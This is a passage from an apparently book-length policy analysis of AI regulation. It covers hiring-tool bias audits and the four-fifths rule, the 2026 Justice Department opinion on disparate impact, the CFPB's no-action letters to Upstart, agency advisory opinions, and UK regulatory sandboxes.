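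Company websites are weak evidence of what the software does. Wilson, Ghosh, Jiang and colleagues looked more closely in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), inspecting the source code of pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants through short computer games. The company tested each model on people whose race and sex it knew, and was supposed to release the model only if it met the four-fifths rule. The auditors found that the code followed this procedure. However, the company paid for the audit, and several of its employees co-authored the paper. The audit also did not check whether the games predicted job performance.

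Evidence on employers comes mainly from New York City, which since July 2023 has required those using certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit comparing selection rates across demographic groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have selected applicants at similar rates across groups, or employers with worse figures may have used the wide discretion the law gives them to decide that their software was not covered. Because of this discretion, the researchers could not tell which employers were breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance".

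Research on the underlying technology gives some reason to doubt such uniformly good results. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) put names associated with different groups on more than 500 résumés and had three openly available language models match them with job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and female-associated names in only 11 percent. These were not commercial hiring products, and a vendor might correct the problem before selling a tool, but it would first have to test for it.

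None of these studies measured the effect of the EEOC's AI documents. The vendor practices in the 2020 paper can only reflect older influences, such as the 1978 Guidelines, and New York's audits are a response to a binding law.

### A rule of thumb as a design target

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* that developers of AI fairness software took one piece of a legal test and turned it into a general measure of discrimination. In law, a low ratio opens an inquiry into the employer's reasons and the available alternatives, but developers can easily treat a ratio of 0.8 as settling whether a tool discriminates.

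Relying on the four-fifths threshold can lead a vendor to stop improving a tool too early. A developer who aims only to meet the threshold has no reason to look beyond a model with a ratio of 0.81, even if an equally accurate one would reach 0.93. Meeting the threshold also doesn't show that the tool works. With enough applicants, software that picked them at random would have a ratio close to 1 but would be useless for hiring.

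Testing race and sex separately can also miss a gap that affects people in a particular combination of the two. Suppose a tool considers 100 applicants in each of four groups and selects 66 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 45 Black women. It selects 105 Black applicants and 126 white applicants, a ratio of 0.83, and the figures for women and men are the same. The tool passes both tests, but the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.68. The EEOC's 2023 document covered such combinations and gave Asian women as an example.

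Defenders of the rule reply that it made testing routine. A personnel manager can apply it with four numbers and no statistical training, and the EEOC described it as a "practical and easy-to-administer" first check that should prompt employers to find out more. The pymetrics audit supports this defence, since the company would not have had that kind of release test without an agreed number, which is easier to write into code than a demand for "no unjustified disparity".

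The rule therefore seems useful as a warning, but problems arise when vendors stop checking once a tool passes. A large employer has enough applicants to add a significance test easily, and the vendor can compare several models before choosing one. Neither the ratio nor a significance test will reveal much for a firm that hires twelve people a year, so it has to rely more on evidence that the tool measures something the job requires.

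### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department rejected much of the legal basis for this testing. In February the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked whether the commission's interpretation of disparate impact was constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that it was not.

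The office's argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, which does not promise equal results. The government may not discriminate by race or pressure private employers to do so. Like the CFPB in its 2026 credit rule, the office worried that liability for effects alone leads to racial balancing, since nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another. Its main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court decided that this was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city did not have strong evidence that it would have lost the suit.

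The office read Congress's 1991 provisions narrowly, as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, but did not conclude that they are void. It also set three limits on liability, which would considerably change our lender's position.

| Issue | How the EEOC had applied Title VII to software | The 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's justification | The tool must relate to the skills the particular job needs | The tool need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests count as job-related unless shown otherwise |
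| Cause of the gap | Selection rates can support a first inference | The applicant must allege, and later prove, that this specific tool caused the gap |
| Alternatives | Passing over a comparably effective version may lead to liability | The applicant must prove that the alternative is equally effective, including its cost, and a reasonable dispute favours the employer |

The lender could probably defend its interview software by explaining that clear speech matters in a call centre, without a study showing that the scores predict good work. An applicant would have to identify the software as the cause before seeing its scores, and could hardly propose a better model without the vendor's data. Both steps are harder with software than with a diploma requirement, which anyone can see in the job advertisement.

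The office also criticized the 1978 Guidelines. It counted 34 essential items of documentation for a validation study comparing scores with job performance, 19 for one based on work samples and 25 for one based on traits. It agreed with the law professor Gail Heriot that a typical employer would find the requirements incomprehensible. These complaints concerned validation, not the four-fifths rule, although the office also objected that employers often have to study outcomes by race before they know whether the Guidelines require anything of them.

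Small employers have a fair complaint about paperwork, but AI vendors have a weaker one because they can validate a tool for one type of job and spread the cost over many customers.

#### The critics' reply

On 1 July a group of former EEOC officials, including Burrows, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which describes effects. They also object that the office relied heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci*, although the majority had already found a way to reconcile the two parts of the statute. They say the office offered no evidence that employers respond by hiring according to race.

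The critics' best argument concerns the employer's burden. In 1989 the Supreme Court left workers with the burden of persuasion on business necessity, and Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991. The office acknowledges this history, yet its presumption that common selection methods are job-related gives employers back much of the advantage Congress removed. The critics' complaint about missing evidence is somewhat weaker, because *Ricci* is an actual example of the behaviour the office describes. But one city does not establish how employers generally behave. As with credit models, the office's worry also has less force when a vendor merely drops an unhelpful variable.

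In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former chair Burrows (2026) calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated decisions. Burrows approved both AI documents and has an obvious stake in their approach. The commission's only Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, has raised a similar concern about "inherent biases" in AI hiring tools, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

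#### What changed for employers

The opinion does not bind courts or change Title VII. Its effect on federal enforcement was also limited because the EEOC had already decided to stop investigating disparate-impact complaints. The law firm Reed Smith expects employers to face much less federal scrutiny and notes that those already using four-fifths calculations and validation studies may be tempted to cut them back.

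Rejected applicants can still sue. In the best-known case about hiring software, Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening tools turned him down for more than a hundred jobs. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday itself could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 allowed his age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age discrimination from its opinion, so its reasoning does not apply to Mobley's age claim.

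The EEOC also plans to rescind its version of the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the commission was aiming for final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission has not invited public comment on withdrawing the interpretive part, which did not require comment when it was adopted. Its separate proposal to end the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements must go through notice and comment because those requirements are binding.

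After the rescission, employers would still have to justify a tool that has a disparate impact, but they would lose the standard method of doing so, which judges had long accepted. The EEOC notes that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines, and the National Law Review contributor advises employers to keep their validation records. If applicants sue our lender in 2027, it will still have to prove that its interview software is job-related, and the vendor's validation study may be the best evidence it has.

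## No-action letters and advisory opinions

Companies that wait for a court ruling may learn what the law required of them years after they bought a piece of software, but some agencies will answer questions beforehand. An agency can reply with a no-action letter, which states only what it intends to do about one firm's product, or an advisory opinion, which gives its reading of the law. The best-documented example for AI is the no-action letter that the CFPB gave the lender Upstart in 2017. The bureau renewed the letter in 2020, and Upstart asked to be released from it eighteen months later.

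### From the SEC to the CFPB

SEC lawyers have answered letters from companies almost since the agency opened in 1934. Typically, a company planning a transaction was unsure whether securities law required registration and described the plan to the staff. If the staff were satisfied, they replied that they would not recommend enforcement action. The SEC began publishing the replies in 1970, and securities lawyers now consult them much as they consult court decisions, although a staff letter does not bind the commission or the courts.

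Under the SEC's procedures, the writer must name the companies involved, because the staff do not answer hypothetical questions. The writer also sets out the facts and proposes an answer, with reasons. The staff ask writers to address only the situation at hand, not every variation that might come up later. This works well for most securities questions. On 27 April 2026, for example, the staff sent a letter to J.P. Morgan's fund management arm about certain investments that its funds make alongside each other, according to Debevoise's *SEC Staff Extends Co-Investment Relief to Open-End Funds* (2026). Such an arrangement stays as described until the company decides to change it.

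The CFPB cautiously adopted no-action letters in 2016. Its staff would say only that they had "no present intention" of recommending action, and they could withdraw a letter at any time for any reason. Bankers were unimpressed, and the ABA Banking Journal criticized the policy in *CFPB Finalizes Unavailing 'No-Action' Letter Policy* (2016). The bureau had designed the program to produce no more than three letters a year, and it issued one in nearly three years. The SEC, which had much shorter procedures, was issuing "scores of no-action letters per year", according to the CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019).

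Under the 2019 version, authorised officials issued letters on behalf of the bureau, to reassure firms that one group of staff would not reverse another's promise. The bureau also dropped its statement that it could withdraw a letter for any reason, noting that other agencies had very rarely ended a letter early. Industry groups supported the changes, all but one of the consumer groups that commented opposed them, and state attorneys general were split.

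One consumer group argued that firms hardly needed such letters, since few technologies raise real doubt about how an established law applies. The bureau disagreed, but the argument fits credit models fairly well. A lender's use of education data raises the familiar legal question of disparate impact. But nobody knows at the start how the model will affect applicants, and an agency can only learn that from data.

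### Applying under the 2025 policy

The CFPB set out its current procedure in its January 2025 *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters*, which is much more demanding than the 2019 version. If our lender wanted a letter for its machine-learning credit model, the application would go through these stages.

| Stage | What the lender does | What the bureau does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Describes the model, names the laws in question and shows that the product meets an unmet consumer need | Checks the firm's record | The lender is under investigation, or has faced an enforcement action over federal consumer law in the past five years |
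| Comment | Waits, and may amend or withdraw the application | Posts it online for 60 days of public comment and invites competitors to apply, as a safeguard against favouritism | The lender withdraws because it does not want to publish a detail the bureau insists on |
| Decision | Can ask for reconsideration if refused | Weighs the application, its own priorities, the risk of litigation and its staff time | The bureau has sole discretion to refuse |
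| Letter | Accepts the conditions, including examination by the bureau | The director signs and publishes it | It covers only the described features and the named laws |
| Use | Reports material changes and any unexpected harm | Makes no findings and brings no cases under those laws | The letter lapses if the product no longer fits the description |
| Expiry, after two years | Carries on without protection unless it obtains a new letter | If it ends a letter early, may allow six months to wind down | The bureau may refuse the wind-down period if consumers are being harmed |

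The first stage would probably worry the lender's lawyers most. An applicant has to explain how consumers would benefit if the bureau let it sell the product "without compliance with the law at issue". A lender normally believes, or at least hopes, that its model complies and only wants to remove some doubt. Its explanation would be close to an admission that the model does not comply, and the bureau would post it on a public website, where a plaintiff's lawyer could read it.

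To show the required benefit, the applicant must also prove that its product meets an untapped need. A claim that the letter would bring the product to more people does not count. Lenders that use machine learning usually argue that they approve people whom older scorecards turn away. Our lender would have to show that these people cannot get comparable credit elsewhere, which is harder.

If the bureau ends a letter early, it promises not to pursue the firm for its conduct while the letter was in force. The promise does not apply if the firm failed to keep to the terms in good faith and consumers were harmed as a result, or if the bureau had no lawful basis for issuing the letter. Under the second exception, a later director who thought the letter was issued unlawfully could reopen the matter.

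### What a letter leaves open

A no-action letter restrains only the agency that issued it. A rejected applicant has five years to sue a lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so someone turned down on the day the lender receives its letter could still sue up to three years after the letter expires. Because the bureau reaches no legal conclusion in a letter, the lender does not get the statutory defence that comes with relying on an official interpretation.

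State attorneys general can enforce both federal and state consumer law, and the bureau acknowledges that its letters "never could bind" them. Bank examiners are also free to act despite a letter. This matters for a company like Upstart because the partner banks that use its model to make loans each answer to their own supervisor.

The bureau can also keep examining the firm. In the standard terms attached to Upstart's first letter, the CFPB (2017) reserved the right to supervise the company and to investigate whether it was complying with the letter.

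Opponents of a letter have few remedies. Consumer groups told the bureau in 2019 that some letters would amount to binding rules made without proper procedure, since they would limit what the bureau could do in future. The bureau answered that agencies routinely decide not to enforce laws and that this is not rulemaking. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges will generally not review a decision not to enforce. A borrower who objects to a letter therefore has to sue the lender and pay to prove discrimination without the bureau's help.

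### The Upstart case

Upstart's model used applicants' education and work history as well as ordinary credit data. In a no-action letter dated 14 September 2017, CFPB staff wrote that they had no present intent to recommend action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter covered the model as Upstart had described it in its application. In its announcement, *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation*, the bureau wrote that it was not endorsing any particular variable or technique.

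In return, Upstart agreed to tell the bureau which applications it received, how it decided which to approve, how it would limit risks to consumers, and whether the model reached people whom lenders had traditionally underserved. The bureau had opened an inquiry into unconventional credit data a few months earlier and wanted evidence. The arrangement appealed to the regulator mainly because it could otherwise have obtained results from a live machine-learning model only through an examination or a legal demand.

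#### The results of August 2019

The CFPB published some of this evidence in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. In Upstart's simulations, the company's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model and gave 16 percent lower average interest rates on approved loans. The bureau did not replicate the simulations.

The traditional model was a hypothetical one that Upstart built from ordinary application and credit-file variables, without machine learning. Upstart compared how the two models would treat its own applicants. Its model approved 27 percent more people than the traditional model, and its average rate was about 16 percent lower (for example, 16.8 percent instead of 20 percent). The bureau did not say whether the two averages covered the same borrowers. The figures also combine the effects of the new data and the new method, so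 they do not show whether the education variables contributed anything.

The reported reduction in rates depends heavily on the comparison used. In 2017 Upstart announced that its non-traditional variables let it charge rates 5.6 percentage points lower than traditional variables alone. A 16 percent reduction equals 5.6 points only if the traditional rate is 35 percent, which is extremely high for an average. The company may have used different loans or a different baseline. A firm that builds its own comparison model also has little reason to make it a good one, and the gap might have been smaller against a competitor's actual scorecard.

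The gains were also uneven. Applicants with credit scores between 620 and 660 were about twice as likely to be approved, and those under 25 were 32 percent more likely. Approvals rose by 13 percent for people with incomes under $50,000, about half the overall increase, so better-off applicants must have gained more. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent across the race, ethnicity and sex groups that Upstart tested.

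The bureau also reported that approval rates and prices for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that required further analysis under the compliance plan. However, the plan mainly tested whether Upstart's model produced larger disparities than the traditional one. If the traditional model approved 40 percent of white applicants and 24 percent of Black applicants, and the new one approved 25 percent more of each, the new rates would be 50 and 30 percent. The ratio between the groups would still be 0.60, although the gap would have grown from 16 points to 20. By that ratio, the plan's comparison would show no larger disparity, but a lawyer applying the ordinary test for disparate impact would still have had reason to investigate.

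The company produced the 27 percent estimate itself and had a financial interest in the outcome. The results still have some value, because the bureau disclosed who had produced the estimate and the increase is large enough that a fair amount of bias in the baseline would not erase it.

#### The second letter

The first letter was due to expire on 11 September 2020. The bureau extended it to 1 December and replaced it on 30 November with a 36-month letter under the 2019 policy, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020). The new letter was broader, covering discrimination and the discouragement of applicants under the credit statute, as well as the bureau's general power over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

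The conditions were also more detailed. Mondaq's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model* reports that Upstart had to test the model regularly for adverse impact and for accuracy within each group. It also had to look for less discriminatory alternatives that met its business needs, continue comparing the model's approvals with those of other models, and tell the bureau about significant changes to the model before making them.

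Upstart's shares began trading on 16 December 2020, at an initial valuation that the CFPB puts at $1.88 billion. In 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through the company. The bureau later complained that Upstart had come to lead the market after receiving its no-action letter, although other firms had similar models, and that outsiders had read the letter as a finding that the model was lawful. The timing suggests that the letter may have helped Upstart grow, but the company might have grown quickly without it, since 2021 was an unusually good year for lenders.

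#### Eight weeks in 2022

On 13 April 2022 Upstart notified the bureau that it planned to use many more variables in deciding whom to approve and what to charge. The bureau asked for more time to review the change. Upstart then applied to shorten the no-action letter's term from 36 months to 18, ending it on 30 May, so that the company could respond promptly to changes in the market. Interest rates were rising fast that spring, and a lender whose model still reflected the previous year's conditions would misprice its loans.

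On 8 June, eight weeks after the notice, the bureau treated the application as a request for termination and ended the letter. Upstart had asked for this, as the CFPB's announcement shows, although the Congressional Research Service has described it as the bureau rescinding the letter.

In the order, the bureau clarified that it had not endorsed Upstart's model or "performed the analysis necessary to conclude" whether the model broke the law, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. Because people might take the letter for an endorsement, the bureau thought it would have to monitor the model more rigorously to keep the letter in effect, and it agreed with Upstart that the review would "prevent them from making quick business decisions".

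It is odd that, after nearly five years, the bureau had protected a lender from enforcement without knowing whether it discriminated. A defender of the letters could correctly answer that a no-action letter never included such a judgement, and that the bureau received data in the meantime. The problem was predictable from the original letter. The staff had promised to leave the product alone while they learned about it, but they did not have enough people to study it as fast as the company changed it.

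#### A fixed description of a moving model

When Upstart announced its first no-action letter, it said its model "improves constantly" by learning from daily repayment data. The letter still remained in effect for years, so the bureau evidently did not treat every round of retraining as a new product. Problems began when Upstart wanted to add variables to the model.

How long a letter lasts depends largely on how the applicant describes the model. If our lender listed the model's sixty variables and the settings of each, the bureau would know what it was protecting, but the letter might lapse at the first substantial update. If the lender instead wrote that it uses "bank account data and machine learning to predict default", the letter would survive almost any change, including one that made the model reject far more Black applicants than the version the bureau reviewed.

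Under the 2025 policy, the bureau expects to decide on a modification within 30 days of accepting the request as complete. Even if the bureau always met that target, a lender that updated its model every quarter would spend about a third of each year waiting, and one that updated monthly would be waiting almost constantly. The lender can keep using the old version in the meantime, but in a market like that of April 2022, it would want to replace that version.

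A better arrangement would tie the letter to a set of tests instead of one version of the model. The lender could describe which changes it expects to make, how it will check each new version for accuracy and for gaps between groups, and what result would stop a release. The letter would then cover any version that passed. The Food and Drug Administration has had a similar power over medical devices since a 2022 law. It can approve a plan for future changes to a device's software, and the maker needs no further approval for changes that follow the plan. To do this for credit, an agency would have to commit to which tests are good enough, which the CFPB avoided doing in its guidance on explaining credit decisions.

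### What the outside monitor found

The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, also examined Upstart's model. In a test it published in February 2020, the company quoted a higher price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. On 1 December 2020, the day after the second no-action letter, Upstart signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020). The agreement appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor for a term running two years from its first report.

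By November 2021, the monitor had found that no variable in the model, including the education variables, was a close proxy for race or national origin. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) noted that the method had limits. A reviewer can check whether one variable predicts an applicant's race, but a machine-learning model combines variables in many ways. Tests on single variables cannot rule out that college type, occupation and length of employment, which might each reveal little, identify a group quite well together.

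In the third report, from September 2022, Relman Colfax identified a less discriminatory alternative that would probably have been workable for a recent version of the model. Upstart had updated the model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor could not recommend that alternative and advised Upstart to apply the same methods to its current and future models. Relman Colfax, which had the company's cooperation, had run into the same difficulty as the bureau had a few months earlier.

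Relman Colfax published its last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), on 27 March 2024. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the monitor found no close proxies and no disparities in price, but did find "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the monitorship ended without the two sides agreeing on how to assess whether the model complied with the credit statute.

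The monitor's findings do not contradict the results the bureau published in 2019. Upstart had compared its model with a traditional one, while the monitor examined the gap between groups of applicants in later versions of the model. A model can approve more people in every group than a traditional one does and still turn down Black applicants much more often than white ones.

A gap in approvals also does not establish that a lender broke the law, even under the effects test that applied at the time. While the monitor was still at work, Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequality, which also affects credit scores. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that the company asked for equally rigorous testing of all lenders. The request is reasonable, since most lenders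 have never let an outside civil rights firm test their models and publish the findings. Without such tests, nobody can say whether Upstart's gap was larger or smaller than its competitors'.

### Letters for AI products since then

After the single letter under the 2016 policy, the bureau's Office of Innovation issued about ten no-action letters and similar orders, according to the Congressional Research Service. They included a second letter to Upstart, letters to Bank of America and the Bank Policy Institute (a trade group) about using cash flow to judge applicants for small loans, and an approval order for Payactiv, which lets workers draw their wages early. Only the letters to Upstart are known to have dealt with a machine-learning credit model.

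As of early December 2026, the CFPB appears not to have issued a no-action letter for any AI product under its January 2025 policy. The policy's demanding conditions and the bureau's reduced staff are likely reasons. The April 2026 change to Regulation B has probably reduced demand further. Upstart wanted a promise that the bureau would not pursue it over unintended effects on protected groups, but the bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover such effects. Lenders may still worry about claims from state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, but a CFPB letter would not protect against those.

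#### The SEC and the CFTC

In February 2026 Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, encouraged fund companies to request no-action letters on the use of technologies such as AI, according to Simpson Thacher's *Daly Discusses the Future of E-Delivery* (2026). Daly acknowledged that disclosures written with AI would raise liability questions but did not consider them insurmountable. No letter on an AI product seems to have followed so far. Fund companies might reasonably hesitate to ask, because a request publicly describes how a firm uses a new technology that may give it a competitive advantage.

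The CFTC's staff have come closer, with letters on trading software. An *introducing broker*, which must register with the CFTC, takes customers' orders for derivatives and passes them to a firm that holds the customers' money. Since 2002 the agency has told some software suppliers that they need not register, as Katten's *Technology Service Vendors* explains. In March 2026 its staff extended this to a crypto wallet maker that wanted to let users trade derivatives. In September they took the same position for suppliers of passive software generally, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Frees Non-Custodial Software Developers From Broker Rules* (2026).

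The relief depends on the software being "passive". Lofchie's *CFTC Grants IB Registration Relief for Crypto Wallet Software Provider* lists what the wallet maker said it would not do: hold users' assets, generate buy or sell signals, or exercise discretion over how orders are routed or carried out. An AI agent that watches the market and places trades for its user does at least two of these things. A developer could therefore rely on the September letter for an interface through which users place their own trades, but would lose that protection by adding an agent that trades for them.

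The CFTC (2024) reminded registered firms in a staff advisory on AI that their existing duties still apply. In October 2026, its chairman, Michael Selig, was still asking the industry how the agency should deal with AI in derivatives markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

### Advisory opinions

An advisory opinion may suit AI better than a no-action letter if the firm asks about its method rather than a particular model's results. Suppose our lender asked the CFPB whether it may use a particular calculation, with a particular reference customer, to choose the reasons on its adverse action notices. The answer would hold however often the lender retrained its model, whereas an opinion on whether the model's approval rates are lawful would be out of date after the next update.

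| Agency | Who has to approve the opinion | What it protects against | How often the agency uses it | Any on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | The bureau, as an official interpretation | Government and private suits under statutes such as the credit discrimination act | A handful in an active year | Apparently not |
| Labor Department (wages and hours) | The division's administrator | All liability under the federal wage law for employers that rely on it in good faith | Regularly in some administrations, and not at all from 2010 to 2017 | Apparently not |
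| EEOC | A majority of the commissioners | Liability under federal discrimination law for employers that rely on it in good faith | Very rarely | Apparently not |
| FTC | The commission, or staff for routine questions | Action by the FTC itself, if the commission gave the advice | A few a year, mostly on competition in health care | Apparently not |

Agencies generally publish the opinions they issue but not the requests they receive, so outsiders cannot tell how many firms asked about AI and got no answer.

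The **CFPB** started its advisory opinion program in 2020. One of its first opinions, that November, dealt with certain free services that let workers draw wages early, and any company fitting the description could use it. The order the bureau gave Payactiv a month later, under its compliance assistance sandbox, covered only Payactiv. The bureau also indicated that it did not intend to write bright-line rules for general standards that depend heavily on the facts of each case. That would rule out many of the questions an AI lender most wants to ask, though not the one about calculating reasons. The bureau can also withdraw an opinion, as it did in June 2026 with the one on special credit programs.

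The **Labor Department** offers the strongest protection. An employer that follows a written opinion of the Wage and Hour administrator in good faith has a complete defence to claims for unpaid wages, even if a court later decides that the administrator was wrong. Because the letters give this protection, they change with the government. In 2019 the department wrote that people who found work through an online marketplace were independent contractors. It withdrew that letter in 2021 and reissued it in 2025. The letter is the nearest the department has come to an opinion on an AI business, since such marketplaces use software to match workers with customers. The department addressed AI directly in 2024, in a bulletin reminding its own field staff, among other things, that employers must pay for hours that automated timekeeping misses.

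An employer that wanted formal approval from the **EEOC** for its interview software would need a majority of the commissioners to vote for that specific product, and the commission has seldom given such approval on any subject. Letters from EEOC staff are informal and give no legal defence.

A company can ask the **FTC** for an advisory opinion on something it plans to do. If the commission issues the opinion, it will not act against the company for following it, provided the company disclosed all the facts and stops promptly if the commission withdraws the opinion. Staff advice gives less protection because the commission can disregard it. The FTC will not give an opinion if that would require extensive investigation or testing, which rules out the most common question about AI products, whether they work as well as the seller claims.

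The FTC has answered one request about an AI tool under a different procedure. The federal rule on children's online privacy lets anyone propose a new method of obtaining a parent's consent, and any company can use a method the FTC approves. In 2023 the video game industry's ratings board and two technology companies asked the FTC to approve software that estimates age from a photograph of the face, to check that the person giving consent for a child is an adult. The FTC took public comments and had a deadline to decide. In March 2024 it turned the request down for the time being, leaving the applicants free to try again. It did not yet have independent measurements of how well the software worked, but it expected a government laboratory to publish tests of such software soon.

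### Britain's joint advice hub

A company in Britain may also have to deal with several regulators over the same product. If our lender offered its credit model there, the Financial Conduct Authority would look at whether the model treats customers fairly, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, would look at how it uses personal data to make decisions about them. Their answers could conflict, and neither regulator could answer on the other's behalf.

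In April 2024 the UK's data protection, financial, competition and communications regulators (the ICO, FCA, CMA and Ofcom) opened the AI and Digital Hub. It was a one-year pilot run through their joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, with about £2 million from the government. A firm could submit a question if its product was innovative, used AI or other digital technology, promised to benefit the public or the economy, and fell under at least two of the four regulators. The regulators sent a single written reply free of charge, aiming to answer new questions within about eight weeks.

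The reply was informal and did not bind the regulators, protect the firm from regulatory action, or replace legal advice. In this respect the hub resembled technical assistance more than a no-action letter or an advisory opinion. Its main product for everyone else was a set of published case studies, each describing a company's question and the joint answer, so that firms with similar plans could read them instead of submitting their own questions.

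The pilot ended in 2025 with modest results. The regulators showed that they could agree on joint answers to individual firms, which American agencies have rarely attempted. The CFPB said in its 2025 policy that it was interested in coordinating no-action letters with other federal agencies, states and foreign regulators, but an American lender still has to approach each of them separately. The case studies cannot show whether the advice changed any of the products, or whether firms with less promising plans stayed away. Upstart also waited about eight weeks in 2022 before it gave up its letter. But a firm that asked the hub before launching its product could reasonably wait that long, and it had no protection to lose if it later changed its model.

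## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm runs its product, often on a limited number of real customers, while the regulator watches. Britain's joint hub, by contrast, advised firms based only on their descriptions of their products. The FCA opened the best-known sandbox in 2016, and others copied it quickly. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 jurisdictions.

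The word now covers schemes that have little in common, and people who argue about sandboxes often have different ones in mind.

| | Computing power and data only | Supervised testing under existing law | Testing with rules waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm gets | Hardware, software and practice data | A regulator's attention and advice during a live test | Permission to ignore or replace named rules |
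| Who is exposed | Nobody outside the firm | A limited number of customers | Customers, up to whatever limit the agreement sets |
| What the regulator learns | What firms are trying to build | How the product treats people | How the product treats people without the rule |
| Examples | The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox | The FCA's Regulatory Sandbox and AI Live Testing | Schemes in Utah and Texas, and two bills in Congress |

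### One test from application to exit report

If our lender wanted to test its machine-learning credit model in Britain through the Regulatory Sandbox, it would have to persuade the FCA that the product is in a field the FCA regulates, is genuinely new, is likely to benefit consumers, needs this kind of testing and is ready for it. The lender would not be ready if it had slides but no working model, and its model would not count as new if it did the same thing as every competitor's.

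The FCA was fairly selective at first, accepting 50 of the 146 applications to the first two rounds, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Of those accepted, 41 firms went on to test. The FCA took applications in rounds until 2021 and has since taken them at any time of year.

The lender then agrees a test plan with an FCA case officer. The plan sets out what the test will measure, how long it will last (often about six months), how many customers it will involve and what would stop it. A firm without a licence also gets a restricted authorisation that permits only the test. The FCA can explain how a rule applies, or modify one of its own rules, but it cannot set aside an Act of Parliament.

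The limit on customers is the main protection, but it also reduces what anyone can learn from the test. If the plan allows 1,000 applicants with a credit limit of £2,000 each, and the model approves 590 of them, the lender can have at most £1.18 million at risk. Suppose that 100 of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and that the model approves 50 percent of them and 60 percent of the other 900. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 5 points, so z = 0.10 / 0.052 ≈ 1.9. This is just below the usual threshold of two, so the lender could not say with confidence that the ten-point gap was real. With 5,000 applicants in the same proportions, z would be about 4.3.

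Time limits cause a similar problem, because a six-month test ends before most defaults appear. The test can still show whether applicants understand the reasons for a refusal, how often staff overrule the model and what people complain about.

During the test, the lender reports to its case officer at agreed intervals. It also needs an exit plan for its customers, since 590 people will still owe money on their cards if it abandons the product. At the end, it writes a report on the results and decides whether to seek a full licence, change the model or give up. The FCA does not routinely publish these reports. Norway's data protection authority publishes the reports from its own AI sandbox, so firms outside the scheme can read its conclusions about each project.

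### The FCA's schemes for AI

The FCA (2026) reported in November that 37 percent of applications to its Regulatory Sandbox and its advice service, Innovation Pathways, involved AI, up from 31 percent in 2025. AI was the most common technology in the applications. Nine in ten applicants were using the services for the first time, and about 70 percent of sandbox applications came from firms no more than two years old. The FCA did not say how many of the AI products it accepted.

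Young firms have the most to gain from a sandbox because they usually have no compliance department. An established bank has one and already talks to its supervisor, but it tends to hesitate to turn on an AI system that it has built and tested internally.

In the FCA's AI Live Testing, firms deploy their systems with real customers, and FCA staff and a technical contractor review how each firm evaluates its system, who is responsible for it and what would make the firm switch it off. The FCA named the first participants, including NatWest, Santander and Monzo, in December 2025. It does not relax its rules for participants, but they can discuss their systems with it before something goes wrong. Since the FCA has ruled out special rules for AI, these discussions are also one of the few ways it can work out what it would accept as good practice.

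The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms at an earlier stage, which are still finding out whether an idea works. It opened in 2025 with computing power and software from the chip maker Nvidia, and its 2026 cohort also has AI models from outside suppliers. A start-up can test a fraud detector on artificial transaction data without buying hardware or affecting real accounts. The FCA learns less from this than from a live test, because artificial data can't show whether real customers would complain or fall into debt. The suppliers also have a commercial interest, since a start-up that builds its prototype on one company's model may well keep using it.

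### The evidence on funding, survival and product design

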